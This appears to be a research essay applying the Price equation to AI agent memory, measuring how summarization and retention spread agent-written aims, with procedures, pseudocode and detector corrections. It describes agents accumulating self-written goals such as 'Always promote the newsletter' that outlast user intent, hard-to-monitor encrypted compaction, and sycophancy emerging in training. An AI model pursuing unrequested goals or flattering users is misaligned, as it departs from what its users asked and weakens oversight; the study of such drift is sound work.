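Suppose a summarizer has a loss rate of 0.3 and a gain rate of 0.1, which give an attractor with a strength of 0.4 and a position of 0.25. Transmission is −0.14 if 60 per cent of the new entries descend from carriers, zero if 25 per cent do, and +0.06 if 10 per cent do. The same summarizer, with the same bias, can therefore make the aim rarer in one store and more common in another. Estimates of the loss and gain rates can reveal the attractor, but a single transmission term can't.

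Perez and colleagues found stronger attractors in freer tasks. Continuing a text produced the strongest and rephrasing the weakest. Ordinary compaction is closest to rephrasing, since its purpose is to preserve what matters in fewer words. A consolidation job that is also meant to find new insights, like Anthropic's "dreams", gives the model more freedom, so its attractors may be stronger. This is an extrapolation, because none of the four properties measured was an aim and no task required compression.

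The chains also show that testing only one rewrite can mislead. In one comparison, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) reviews later work that found similar cumulative distortion in repeated translation and paraphrasing.

Newer chain experiments have tested what agents learn from experience. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In each chain, eight agents played one life each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Liu compared these chains with a single agent that played eight lives and remembered everything. With all six models, the chain learned less than the single agent and finished at about the level the single agent reached after four lives.

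Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries, and the length limit on the notes accounted for only a small part. A person could state each game's rules within 300 characters, and an agent given that statement nearly always won. When Liu kept the limit but let each writer see the full record of earlier lives, the chain recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss in the games with the largest losses. For one model, the share of the rules included in the notes rose from 24 to 47 per cent. Telling the writers to record their evidence, or to keep a structured list of what they had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference.

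Zhang and colleagues reached a similar result with 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. They had the model write lessons from correct solutions to the puzzles. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, but when it revised them after each puzzle, its accuracy had fallen to 53 per cent by the tenth round. Both experiments concern knowledge about tasks, not aims, but they support keeping the original record and writing each new summary from it.

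Liu's method would also suit a study of aims. The rules of each game are known in advance, so a reader can grade every rule in a note as right, wrong or absent. Grading aims the same way would help distinguish deletion (absent) from distortion (wrong), which a single retention rate cannot do.

### Which term does the shaping

A store can fill up with notes about growth even if those notes survive no better than others. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, illustrates the problem with three simulations of singing. Each has 1,000 singers per generation, and every singer learns from five members of the previous generation. In the first, selection favors simple songs because singers with simpler songs attract more learners. In the second, there is no selection because learners choose their teachers at random, but they forget details and fill the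 gaps with something more predictable. In the third, selection favors complex songs because their singers attract more learners, but the learners simplify what they hear by enough to outweigh this. Songs become simpler over 20 generations in all three simulations, and the curves look almost identical.

Nettle argues that we are too quick to explain traits by selection because we are used to thinking about genetics. DNA copying doesn't depend on what the DNA encodes, so the transmission term in genetics is usually close to zero, which leaves selection to explain traits that look designed. People instead reconstruct culture from what they have heard, using their own memory, habits and purposes, so they change it in consistent directions. Chain experiments with people, which allow no selection, have produced grammatical regularity, common musical rhythms and other features that look designed.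 Nettle therefore suggests that design in culture may owe more to transmission biases than to selection, although some experiments have found both.

If this is also true of agent memory, the model that writes the summaries would be the main influence on which aims spread. Nettle traces people's biases partly to genetic evolution, which shaped the minds that do the learning. A model's biases come from its training, and the developer's prompt can add to them. Perez and colleagues found that fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, strengthened the pull towards low toxicity and weakened the pull on reading difficulty. So a developer may want a transmission bias. But the same training may also pull a user's unusual but deliberate instruction towards something more ordinary.

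If a thousand stores use the same summarizer, the same aim could appear in all of them without any notes passing between agents. This would look like contagion to anyone monitoring the agents, but isolating them would not stop it. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a comparable pattern in training, in which separate runs became more alike over ten generations. The paper attributes this to the model's built-in expectations about language.

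But Nettle's conclusion may not carry over to every memory system. Software can copy a file exactly, which makes the transmission term zero. Developers also ask summarizers to preserve content, which is seldom a person's main purpose in retelling a story. In Zahn and Chana's constraint test, far more constraints disappeared than changed.

In *Cultural Selection*, the philosopher of biology Lewens favours a hybrid of the two explanations. Attraction affects which variants people are likely to produce, and selection affects which of them become common. The two can also build on each other, as when a better ship's compass, in an example Lewens imagines, spreads because its design is easy to work out. Once many people know the design, someone is more likely to improve it further.

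In the bookshop, the summarizer might often turn remarks about the newsletter into mild goals, such as "Mention the newsletter". If the software keeps the notes the agent uses most, it may keep several of these, each of which a later summary could turn into "Always promote the newsletter". If so, a developer may have to correct both the rewriting and the rule for keeping notes.

Lewens also raises a deeper problem for the Price equation. In one example, talented bakers admire other talented bakers, and each independently invents the same excellent technique as their hero. Because the admirers' technique matches their hero's, the transmission term is zero and the equation attributes the technique's spread to selection, even though the admirers' own skill explains much of it. The same attractor can therefore change content in one case and produce what looks like faithful copying in another.

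A trained summarizer could do the same. If it tends to write "grow the newsletter" for any small shop, a note with that aim will usually have a descendant with that aim, and the loss rate will be low. The gain rate helps to detect this. Suppose 90 per cent of carriers' descendants have the aim. If none of the other notes' descendants have it, the old notes evidently made a difference. If 90 per cent of the other notes' descendants also have it, the summarizer would probably have written the aim anyway, and deleting the old notes would not get rid of it. When every note in a store already carries the aim, there are no other notes to compare, so it is impossible to tell the two explanations apart.

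## Recording the data and estimating both terms

The experiments described so far each recorded only part of what the Price equation needs. Salle and colleagues tracked which constraints survived but not how many copies each left, and the telephone-game chains had no selection to measure. Estimating both terms for a working memory store requires planning the recording before the round, because the old text may be gone afterwards. Vaughan compares seven coding agents in *Context Compaction Showdown* and finds that most replace older conversation with a summary.

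### The procedure

1. List the aims to look for, with a scoring rule and some borderline examples for each. Choose the unit and the rule for dividing ancestry at the same time. Keep users' task goals, users' rules and the agent's self-written goals on separate lists.
2. Save the whole store just before the round, along with the summarizer's prompt, its model version and everything else it will read.
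3. Give every unit a permanent identifier. When a model rewrites a unit, the new version gets its own identifier and a pointer to the old one.
4. Log every retrieval and edit between rounds.
5. Save the store again as soon as the round ends. If the agent resumes work first, its next notes will look like products of the round.
6. Shuffle the entries from both snapshots together, remove dates and identifiers, and have one judge score them all with the same prompt.
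7. Assign ancestry without looking at the scores.
8. Calculate the terms and check that they add up to the observed change.

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends logging each memory's source type, time, author, supporting evidence and update history, along with the operation that produced it. The author and source type matter most here because they distinguish users' goals from those the agent wrote itself.

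The shuffling in step 6 helps keep a judge who expects aims to fade from scoring later entries more harshly. The judge may still recognize the later entries, because summaries tend to be terse.

This pseudocode handles merged entries and entries without ancestors. `share[i, j]` is old entry i's share in the ancestry of new entry j.

```
function price_terms(old, new, share, score):
    p_old = mean of score[i] over old
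    p_new = mean of score[j] over new

    linked   = entries in new with at least one ancestor
    arrivals = entries in new with none
    stop if linked is empty        # the terms are undefined

    for each j in linked:
        check that share[i, j] adds up to 1 over old
        inherited[j] = sum of share[i, j] * score[i] over old

    n = count(arrivals) / count(new)
    selection    = (1 - n) * (mean of inherited[j] over linked - p_old)
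    transmission = (1 - n) * mean of (score[j] - inherited[j]) over linked
    from_new     = 0 if arrivals is empty, otherwise
                   n * (mean of score[j] over arrivals - p_old)

    check that selection + transmission + from_new
          equals p_new - p_old, within rounding error
    return selection, transmission, from_new
```

An entry's inherited score is the weighted average of its parents' scores, as in the earlier calculation for merged entries. The selection line gives the same result as the covariance formula. The earlier example with two new notes is a good test of the code, which should return +0.08, −0.20 and +0.12.

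The final check can pass on bad data, so it also helps to check whether the pipeline recorded anything. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM agent whose software, on one path, never called the function for saving memories. The store stayed at its starting contents, no error appeared, and memory had no significant effect in a 50-task evaluation.

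### Four ways to recover ancestry

| Method | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers kept by the software | Very little once built | Loses the link when a model merges entries |
| Citations demanded of the summarizer | A few extra tokens per line | Wrong citations; the request may also change the summary |
| Text similarity | Seconds of computing per summary | Misses descendants whose content changed; can favour long sources |
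| Deleting an entry and rerunning the summary | At least one extra summary per entry | Misses entries that duplicate each other; confuses chance with influence |

Identifiers are reliable for tracing ancestry when software copies, edits or deletes a whole entry, but less so when it merges entries. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* describes a log that records whether each change created, modified or deleted a memory, and who or what made the change. Suppose an agent merges the sign-ups note into "Draft the December issue" by editing the December note and deleting the other. The log would contain one modification and one deletion, with nothing to connect them. An analyst who inferred ancestry from this log would get a selection term of −0.50 and a transmission term of +1.00. If both notes were counted as equal parents of the merged note, the selection term would be zero and the transmission term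 +0.50.

IBM's open-source library altk-evolve avoids this by keeping count through merges. It extracts short lessons from an agent's past tasks, then has a model merge near-duplicates into "guidelines", each of which records how many lessons went into it. The software requires these counts to add up to the original number of lessons, and carries over unchanged any lesson the model leaves out. Jayaram and colleagues added the requirement after two failures. One version of the software had silently dropped the counts during merging, and another counted a lesson twice whenever the model repeated its index number. (Even a correct total could hide one lesson counted twice and another omitted, so it is safer to check every identifier.)

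These counts also show how merging affects a selection term. In one run, 290 lessons became 191 guidelines, 144 of them from a single lesson each. The other 47 combined the remaining 146 lessons. With equal parentage, an unmerged lesson has a copy number of 1 and a merged one averages 47/146, or 0.32. Lessons with near-duplicates made up 50 per cent of the old store, but their descendants make up 25 per cent of the new one, so the selection term for this trait is −0.26. An aim that an agent has written down many times can therefore appear to be strongly selected against when the software has only removed repetition. Weighting each guideline by its count removes this effect.

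Citations can cover cases that identifiers miss, because the summarizer can list the entries behind each line it writes. But *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model generates citations like any other text, so they can misrepresent the sources. Asking for citations may also change the summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that a developer's own summarization prompt replaces the default one, so the analyst should copy the default wording and add only the request for citations. The analyst can then run some stores without the request to test whether it affects which aims survive.

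Sources can also be inferred from text similarity, without the summarizer having to report them. Hou and colleagues take each sentence an agent writes, find the best-matching stretch of text in each input document, and choose the document whose stretch is closest in meaning. In tests on Chinese-language answers from three models, this identified the right type of source (the user's prompt, a web page or the model's own knowledge) for 66 to 79 per cent of sentences. Comparing each output sentence with every input sentence was right only 41 to 57 per cent of the time. That method favours long documents, since a web page with thousands of sentences is more likely to contain a chance match than a prompt with two or three. Matching by shared words failed on nearly every sentence because the models had paraphrased heavily.

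Picking the right source from a few dozen notes about one bookshop is probably harder than choosing among three types of source. The bias towards long documents could also matter in consolidation, where a job reads short notes alongside long transcripts. If a line came from a note but the analyst's software attributes it to a transcript, the line will wrongly appear to have no ancestor in the store.

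Deleting an entry tests its influence directly. The analyst removes one old entry, reruns the summary and checks whether the new line still appears. This can identify a summarizer that would write "grow the newsletter" for any small shop, since the line would return without the note. But the test takes a lot of compute. In an example in Anthropic's *Compaction*, one compaction reads 180,000 tokens. Deleting each of 40 notes in turn, with five runs per note to allow for random variation, would take 200 runs and 36 million input tokens. Since any one of several similar notes can be enough to produce the line, the analyst also needs to delete them together.

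A sensible approach is to trace ancestry by identifiers for entries that no model has merged and by citations for the rest, then check a random sample of the citations by deletion. If the checks often contradict the citations, the analyst should report both terms under each plausible ancestry.

### What current software exposes

OpenAI's compacted context is only partly readable. According to *Compact conversation*, the reference page for OpenAI's compaction endpoint, the result contains all of the user's messages, followed by a single encrypted item. The analyst can therefore read in full any rule the user typed, but has to infer from behaviour any goal that appeared only in the agent's own messages, because such a goal can survive only in the encrypted item. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* also documents an encrypted compaction item.

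Other systems expose more. The rows on OpenHands and Roo Code, two coding agents, rely on Vaughan's comparison.

| Pipeline | What the analyst can read | Recorded ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's altk-evolve | Lessons and guidelines | Number of lessons behind each guideline |
| Anthropic's memory stores | Current memories and past versions | Edits to the same memory, but not merges |
| Anthropic's "dreams" | Old store, new store and the job's transcript | No entry-by-entry links documented |
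| Anthropic's API compaction | The summary, plus any old messages the developer saved | None unless the prompt requests citations |
| OpenHands | Full event log | Which events compaction hid |
| Roo Code | Old segments and the summary | A tag linking each condensed segment to its summary |
| OpenAI's compaction endpoint | The user's messages | None for the encrypted item |

Of these, Anthropic's memory stores come closest to providing the data required for the procedure. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each memory has an identifier and a content hash (a short code calculated from its text), so software can detect exact copies without a judge. The session's event log also records the agent's reads, so the analyst can count retrievals. The analyst would still have to add the links between merged memories.

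Experiments on session summaries are easiest to run without the provider's built-in compaction. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction*, a manual page for its testing software Inspect, lists several methods. The automatic setting tries the provider's compaction first, which could produce an encrypted item with an OpenAI model. The summary setting is therefore a better choice, since it has a model write a summary of the message history.

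### How a detector can create a false change

Suppose 40 per cent of the entries in a large store carry the sign-ups aim. The summarizer turns each entry into one shorter descendant without adding or removing the aim, so the true value of both terms is zero. The detector, which could be a judge model or a person, finds the aim in 90 per cent of the long old entries that carry it but in only 70 per cent of the short new ones that do. It never flags an entry that lacks the aim.

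The measured frequency falls from 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36 to 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.28. Since every entry has one descendant, the measured selection term is zero, and the whole change of −0.08 appears in the transmission term. If the detector's misses before and after are independent, the summarizer also appears to have a loss rate of 30 per cent and a gain rate of about 4 per cent. The apparent gains come from carriers that the detector missed the first time but whose descendants it caught.

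Real detectors depend on wording. When Zerhoudi and colleagues tested detectors on safety rules phrased as facts, the Knowledge Triage classifier missed many of the rules and a set of hand-written word patterns recognized none. A summarizer that rephrased commands as facts could therefore appear to delete rules it had kept.

The correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of true carriers that the detector finds, and specificity (Sp) is the share of non-carriers that it correctly leaves unflagged. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the measured frequency combines true carriers that the detector finds with non-carriers that it flags by mistake:

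measured frequency = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for the true frequency gives:

**p = (measured frequency + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)**

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judge models. In the example, specificity is 1, so the corrected frequencies are 0.36/0.9 = 0.40 and 0.28/0.7 = 0.40, and the false change disappears.

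The analyst must estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for the old and new entries. Using an average sensitivity of 0.8 for both would give frequencies of 0.45 and 0.35, which makes the false change larger (−0.10). People can label a sample from each snapshot to get these estimates. A random sample may contain almost no carriers of a rare aim, so the analyst will need to add some entries written to carry it.

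Detector errors also shrink the selection term. If they don't depend on how many descendants an entry has, measured selection equals true selection multiplied by Se + Sp − 1 for the old entries. In a large store with the same proportions as the original ten-note example, true selection is +0.20 and true transmission is −0.30. With the same detector, measured selection is 0.9 × 0.20 = +0.18. The measured frequency falls from 0.36 to 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21, a change of −0.15, so measured transmission is −0.15 − 0.18 = −0.33. To correct both terms, the analyst divides measured selection by 0.9 to get +0.20, then subtracts that from the corrected total change, which gives a transmission term of −0.10 − 0.20 = −0.30.

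*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when Se + Sp − 1 is small, as it is for a poor detector. An error of 0.02 in the measured frequency becomes an error of about 0.024 in the corrected frequency when Se + Sp − 1 is 0.85, but 0.10 when it is 0.2. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a judge recognized only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in a customer-facing agent and reported a rate of zero. Such a zero is weak evidence that nothing is there. If a store had ten entries with a subtle aim and the detector caught each independently with a probability of 0.2, it would miss all ten about one time in nine.

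False alarms are a bigger problem than missed entries when an aim is rare. If 1 per cent of entries carry an aim, a detector with 0.9 sensitivity and 0.95 specificity will flag nearly 6 per cent of entries, and about 85 per cent of those flags will be wrong.

### Why stores are the independent units

The Price equation is exact for the store the analyst recorded. Sampling error arises when the analyst uses that record to estimate what the same summarizer would do to other stores, or to the same store on another day.

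Entries from one store are not independent evidence, because one model rewrites them in one job. If it leaves out a whole topic, ten notes may disappear together. A standard formula gives the effective number of entries as the total divided by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of entries in each store and ρ is the correlation between the fates of entries in the same store. With 20 stores of 50 entries and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 entries carry about as much information as 93 independent ones.

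Results also vary between repeated runs. Jayaram and colleagues ran an agent several times with identical settings and found that about 32 of 168 tasks changed between success and failure, although the overall score barely changed. They measured task results rather than summaries, but a single consolidation run could be misleading in the same way. Running the job several times on each store reduces this noise. If the conclusion is about stores in general, though, the independent unit is the store, and fifty reruns on the bookshop's memory would provide little evidence about a dentist's. Successive rounds on one store are not independent either, because each starts from the previous round's output.

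A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in both terms from the variation among stores. The analyst calculates the two terms for each store and averages each term across the stores. The software then draws the same number of stores at random, allowing repeats, and averages again. Each drawn store keeps all its entries and rounds. After thousands of draws, the middle 95 per cent of the averages for each term gives its confidence interval.

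The intervals should also include uncertainty about the detector's accuracy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a good template. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs labelled by people, the model's sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity 91/94. In each of 10,000 draws, the analysis resampled 82 whole papers, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity from the range those counts allow, and applied the correction. A study of memory would resample stores instead of papers and draw sensitivity and specificity separately for old and new entries.

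A bootstrap can't make up for having few stores. Five stores allow only 126 different resamples, and if none of the five contains an unusual kind of note, no resample will either.

### Planted aims

These demands are much harder to meet when an aim is rare. Estimating a loss rate near 50 per cent to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 independent descendants of carriers. If one store in a hundred contains the aim and each carrier supplies one descendant, the analyst needs about 9,600 stores. Inserting the aim into every store studied would reduce that number to about 96.

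To plant an aim, the analyst copies a real store and adds the aim as an entry with known wording. A second copy gets a control entry of similar length in the same position, such as "The newsletter goes out on Fridays" instead of "Increase newsletter sign-ups". If the aim turns up in the control copy after consolidation, it came from the model or from something else in the store. The analyst can also calibrate the detector by planting some aims in long form and others in terse form, then measuring its sensitivity to each.

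*When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) uses a stricter version of this design to test whether consolidation erases information about where a claim came from. It changes only the authority of the source and keeps the claim and the later task the same. The same method could compare users' goals with goals the agent wrote itself. One copy of the store would record "Increase newsletter sign-ups" as the owner's instruction, and the other would record it as the agent's own inference. If consolidation kept the first more often, the recorded source would have to be the cause, because the wording is identical.

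Planted aims show how a particular summarizer treats a particular entry in a particular kind of store. Because the experimenter sets their starting frequency, estimating how often agents form such aims requires unaltered stores, and many of them if the aims are rare.

A planted aim may also behave differently from one that arose unprompted. The bookshop agent's goal came with a sign-up box, a second note and transcripts of the work, any of which might lead a summarizer to keep the goal or write it again. A single inserted line has no such support, so it might disappear more easily, or it might stand out as unusual and survive more often. Nobody appears to have measured which happens.

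Experimenters could reduce the difference by collecting aims that agents wrote unprompted in earlier sessions and copying them, along with the related notes and transcripts, into memory stores for similar businesses. This would still cover only the aims that someone had already noticed.

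## Testing what causes each term

Suppose the bookshop agent has 100 notes, and 40 of them carry the sign-ups aim. Half of the notes are about web pages. The owner keeps asking for web pages, so the agent often reads these notes, and they leave 1.5 descendants each on average. The other notes leave 0.5 each. The agent also tends to mention sign-ups when it writes about web pages, so 30 of the 40 carriers are web-page notes. In a round with no rewriting, the carriers leave 30 × 1.5 + 10 × 0.5 = 50 of the 100 descendants. The aim frequency rises from 0.40 to 0.50, so the selection term is +0.10.

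The aim spread only because it was in notes that the agent needed for another reason. Web-page notes left 1.5 descendants and the other notes left 0.5, whether or not they mentioned sign-ups.

Other causes could produce the same +0.10. In this diagram, an arrow means "affects":

```
Hitchhiking aim:  aim ← web-page work → usefulness → retrieval → copying
Useful aim:       aim → usefulness → retrieval → copying
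Searchable aim:   aim → retrieval → copying
```

A hitchhiking aim doesn't affect copying. Working on web pages leads the agent both to write the aim down and to need the note again. A useful aim makes the note worth reading, perhaps because the owner often asks for sign-up forms. A searchable aim makes the note turn up in searches even when it doesn't help, because a phrase like "grow the business" resembles many requests.

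If an aim is searchable, the remedy is to change the search. If it is hitchhiking, ranking notes about sign-ups lower would mostly make the agent worse at web pages, and the aim would stop spreading anyway if the owner stopped asking for web pages.

Comparing notes on the same topic exposes the hitchhiking here, but only because we already know that the topic is the common cause. Comparing only equally useful notes would hide the effect of a useful aim, since usefulness is how that aim gets copied. Planting the aim at random is safer. In each pair of similar notes, a coin toss decides which one gets the sign-ups line and which gets a neutral control line, and the analyst compares their copy numbers. The coin toss doesn't depend on topic or usefulness, so a consistent difference across many pairs must come from the line itself.

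### When the terms measure causes

The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes "selection of" a trait, where the trait goes with high copy numbers for whatever reason, from "selection for" a trait, where the trait causes them. The hitchhiking aim is an example of "selection of". In *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, Okasha and Otsuka use this distinction to argue that the covariance alone can never establish selection for anything. The covariance can also be zero when the trait does affect copy numbers, if a second influence cancels the first. For example, the sign-ups aim might make notes easier to find but also make them look like duplicates, which the consolidation job merges.

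The nested form of the equation has the same weakness. A herd of fast deer does better than a herd of slow deer, but this may be only because fast deer survive better as individuals. Likewise, a consolidation job that evaluates each statement separately will produce selection between files if one file holds more of the statements the job favors.

Okasha and Otsuka make the less familiar point that even a claim about "selection of", which leaves open why carriers leave more copies, needs causal assumptions to say how much of the change is due to selection. They compare overlooking this to confusing how much of the money in a purse is in coins and how much in notes with how much came from each source. Answering the second question means imagining how much the purse would hold without one of its sources.

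In the original ten-note store, the aim frequency fell from 0.40 to 0.30. If the job had copied the same notes the same number of times without rewriting them, the frequency would have been 0.60, so rewriting changed it by −0.30, which is the ordinary transmission term. If the job had instead left one descendant per note and rewritten them as before, the frequency would have been 0.20, so unequal copying changed it by +0.10. This is the covariance in the alternative form of the equation; the covariance in the standard form is +0.20.

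These two differences add up to −0.20, but the actual change was −0.10. Selection and transmission together cause a loss of 0.10 that would disappear if either stopped, so both differences include it. The differences add up to the actual change only when copy number and change in aim score are uncorrelated.

The calculation also relies on assumptions about what affects what:

- An entry's copy number does not affect its aim score or how the model rewrites it.
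- The result of the rewriting does not affect the copy number.
- Nothing else affects both the copy number and the rewriting.
- Switching off one process leaves the rest of the system working as before.

Okasha and Otsuka give a biological case that breaks the third assumption. A gene makes animals more fertile but also makes them move to a high-radiation area, which lowers their survival and raises their mutation rate. In a memory store, note length could have a similar double effect, since long notes may match more searches and also lose more detail when summarized. If so, and the agent writes about its own goals at length, neither term isolates one process.

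The effect of selection also depends on how the model would have changed the entries that the job deleted. Under Price's rule, those entries count as unchanged. Okasha and Otsuka would instead use the changes the model would have made, but they concede that no one can observe those changes.

Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, objects that this account sets aside hidden common causes for simplicity and that its counterfactuals lack good justification. Glymour prefers partial derivatives, which give the effect of a small change in one quantity while the others stay fixed. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* also argues that a simple partition of the change supports counterfactual claims without elaborate formal methods. The dispute matters less for agent memory than for wild animals, because a developer can copy a memory store, switch off one process and observe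 the result instead of imagining it.

### Hitchhiking in model training

The closest measured precedent comes from reinforcement learning, a stage of training that makes a model more likely to give responses that earn a high reward. Soubki and colleagues treat every possible pair of a prompt and a response as a member of a population. A pair's copy number, ω, is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average of ω is 1, so there is no mean to divide by. If s is a pair's trait score, the change in the trait's average level is:

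ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs)

A hitchhiker is a trait that training makes more or less common even though the reward does not explicitly target it. In a historical example, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and curled tails.

A small simulation shows hitchhiking in isolation. It has 512 prompts with 16 possible responses each, and every response has a hidden quality that determines its chance of a reward. A second trait was made more common among high-quality responses in some runs and less common in others. The trait spread in the first set of runs and declined in the second, although the reward never depended on it.

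They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four answer options. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In five of the six versions of the training, each question came with a user's suggestion, such as "My guess is B", which was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the version. The sixth version had no suggestions. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question, and the researchers repeated each version three times.

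The sycophancy test used 512 fixed questions, each with two different wrong suggestions. The score was how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the user suggested it, minus how often it chose that same answer when the user suggested the other wrong one. A model that always chose B would score 0, and one that always copied the user would score 1.

Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. If the training suggestions were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or there were none, suggestions in the test had almost no effect by the end of training. The sum of the selection terms matched the measured change to within 0.033 in every version.

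However, following the user was probably not a hitchhiker in the same sense as the trait in the simulation. Guessing among four options is right 25 per cent of the time, so copying a suggestion that is right half the time doubles the reward. Copying helped earn the reward, so it was more like the useful aim in the diagram. The covariance tracked the trait closely in both experiments, although the trait caused the reward in only one of them.

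The transmission term, Δs, is zero by construction in this work, because whether a given response follows a wrong suggestion doesn't depend on which version of the model produces it. The researchers also tracked features inside another model. Training could have changed those features' scores, so they trained only the layers after the one they measured. With compaction, Δs may not be zero, because compaction changes the text that carries the aim. The study is therefore a precedent for measuring the selection term but not the transmission term.

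### A market with a neutral control

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) let both processes operate and added a control that removes one of them. Each run lasted 25 rounds and had 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their system prompts. In each round, all the agents had to submit an answer to the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

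Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500, so three in a row bankrupted a new agent. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token the agent wrote cost one unit. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one. Claude wrote the new agent's prompt by rewriting a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors, with instructions to vary it but no information about the market. The agents didn't know the payment rules either, had no memory, and got no feedback.

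The neutral condition involved no money. The experimenters removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts. They ran each condition ten times.

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
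| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founders with descendants at the end (of 20) | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though the market never penalized errors. Agents that wrote more also tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.82), so charging for length also selected against accuracy. Prompts from the market's last rounds include lines such as "You are a silent calculator".

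The neutral condition estimates the effect of rewriting without selection by removing and copying prompts at random. A prompt's effect on accuracy therefore can't influence how many descendants it has, and any consistent trend must come from the rewriting. Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in this condition, but with ten runs the rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117). It is plausible, but not established, that rewriting tends to make prompts more careful.

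The control still changes how both markets should be interpreted. In the token market, accuracy fell by 27 points but ended 57 points below the neutral condition. If rewriting does favour careful prompts, selection had to counteract that bias as well. In the accuracy market, accuracy rose by 57 points but ended only 27 points above the neutral condition. That gap may understate the effect of selection, because the neutral condition replaced about 48 agents per run and the accuracy market only about 19, so rewriting had more chances to change the prompts in the neutral condition. The extra tokens in the accuracy market did not differ significantly from the neutral result, so Pilgrim and colleagues do not attribute them to selection.

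The last row of the table shows that even with random removal, only about a third of the founders still had descendants at the end, and the most successful founder's line made up 32 per cent of the final population on average. A few notes could similarly take over a memory store by chance.

An earlier experiment lacked this control. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents play a donor game in which one agent gives up some of its resources and another receives twice that amount. After 12 rounds, the richer half survives. New agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then modify those strategies to create their own. This repeats for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models that are now old.

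Cooperation increased across generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and declined slightly with GPT-4o. In six generations of the best Claude run, generous agents were more likely to survive, which suggests selection. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, which suggests a bias in the rewriting. In every run, the richest agents survived and new agents wrote their own strategies, so we can't tell from the results how much each process contributed. The agents also knew the goal of the game, so a new agent could have raised its donations deliberately. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not rule out a rewriting bias, and suggest comparing new agents' strategies while keeping the rest of the population fixed.

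### A two-by-two experiment for memory

Pilgrim and colleagues randomized selection but never switched off rewriting. A memory experiment can do both, because software can copy a note exactly. The analyst makes four copies of each store and runs each copy under a different combination of rules. The figures below assume that 40 per cent of notes carry the aim at the start, that ordinary retention and retrieval raise that share to 60 per cent, and that the summarizer removes the aim from half of the carriers' descendants.

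| | Ordinary summarizing | Exact copying |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary retention and retrieval** | Both processes: −0.10 | Selection alone: +0.20 |
| **Random retention and retrieval** | Rewriting alone: −0.20 | Neither process: 0 |

The top row shows that summarizing makes a difference of −0.30 when retention is ordinary. The left column shows that ordinary retention makes a difference of +0.10 when notes are summarized. Okasha and Otsuka's reasoning gave the same two differences for the ten-note store, but here they come from an experiment. Random retention with exact copying is a check on the procedure. If the aim frequency changes consistently under those conditions, the randomization or the record is faulty.

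Random retention also keeps some notes that the software would normally delete, so the analyst can see what the summarizer does to them instead of guessing.

We measure the interaction between selection and rewriting by comparing the ordinary pipeline with the sum of their separate effects. Selection alone gives +0.20 and rewriting alone gives −0.20, so without interaction the ordinary pipeline would show no change. It shows −0.10, so the interaction is −0.10.

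Some interaction is unavoidable, because selection gives even a consistent summarizer more of the aim to strip. If the loss rate u and the gain rate v are the same under ordinary and random retention, then:

**interaction = −(u + v) × selection term**

Here that is −0.5 × 0.20 = −0.10, which accounts for the whole gap. A different result would mean that u or v depends on which notes the summarizer receives. For example, the summarizer might preserve an aim better when five notes repeat it than when one note mentions it. The analyst should therefore compare u and v, as well as the changes in frequency, under the two kinds of retention.

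### Making the randomization fair

Random retention should delete and copy as many notes as the ordinary rules do. One way to do this is to shuffle the list of copy numbers from an ordinary run and assign them to the notes. The store then shrinks by the same amount, but the aim doesn't influence which notes survive.

Even so, a single store can change a lot by chance. If a store holds ten notes, four of which carry the aim, and the software randomly deletes five, the aim frequency typically rises or falls by about 0.16. Only the average change over many stores should be close to zero.

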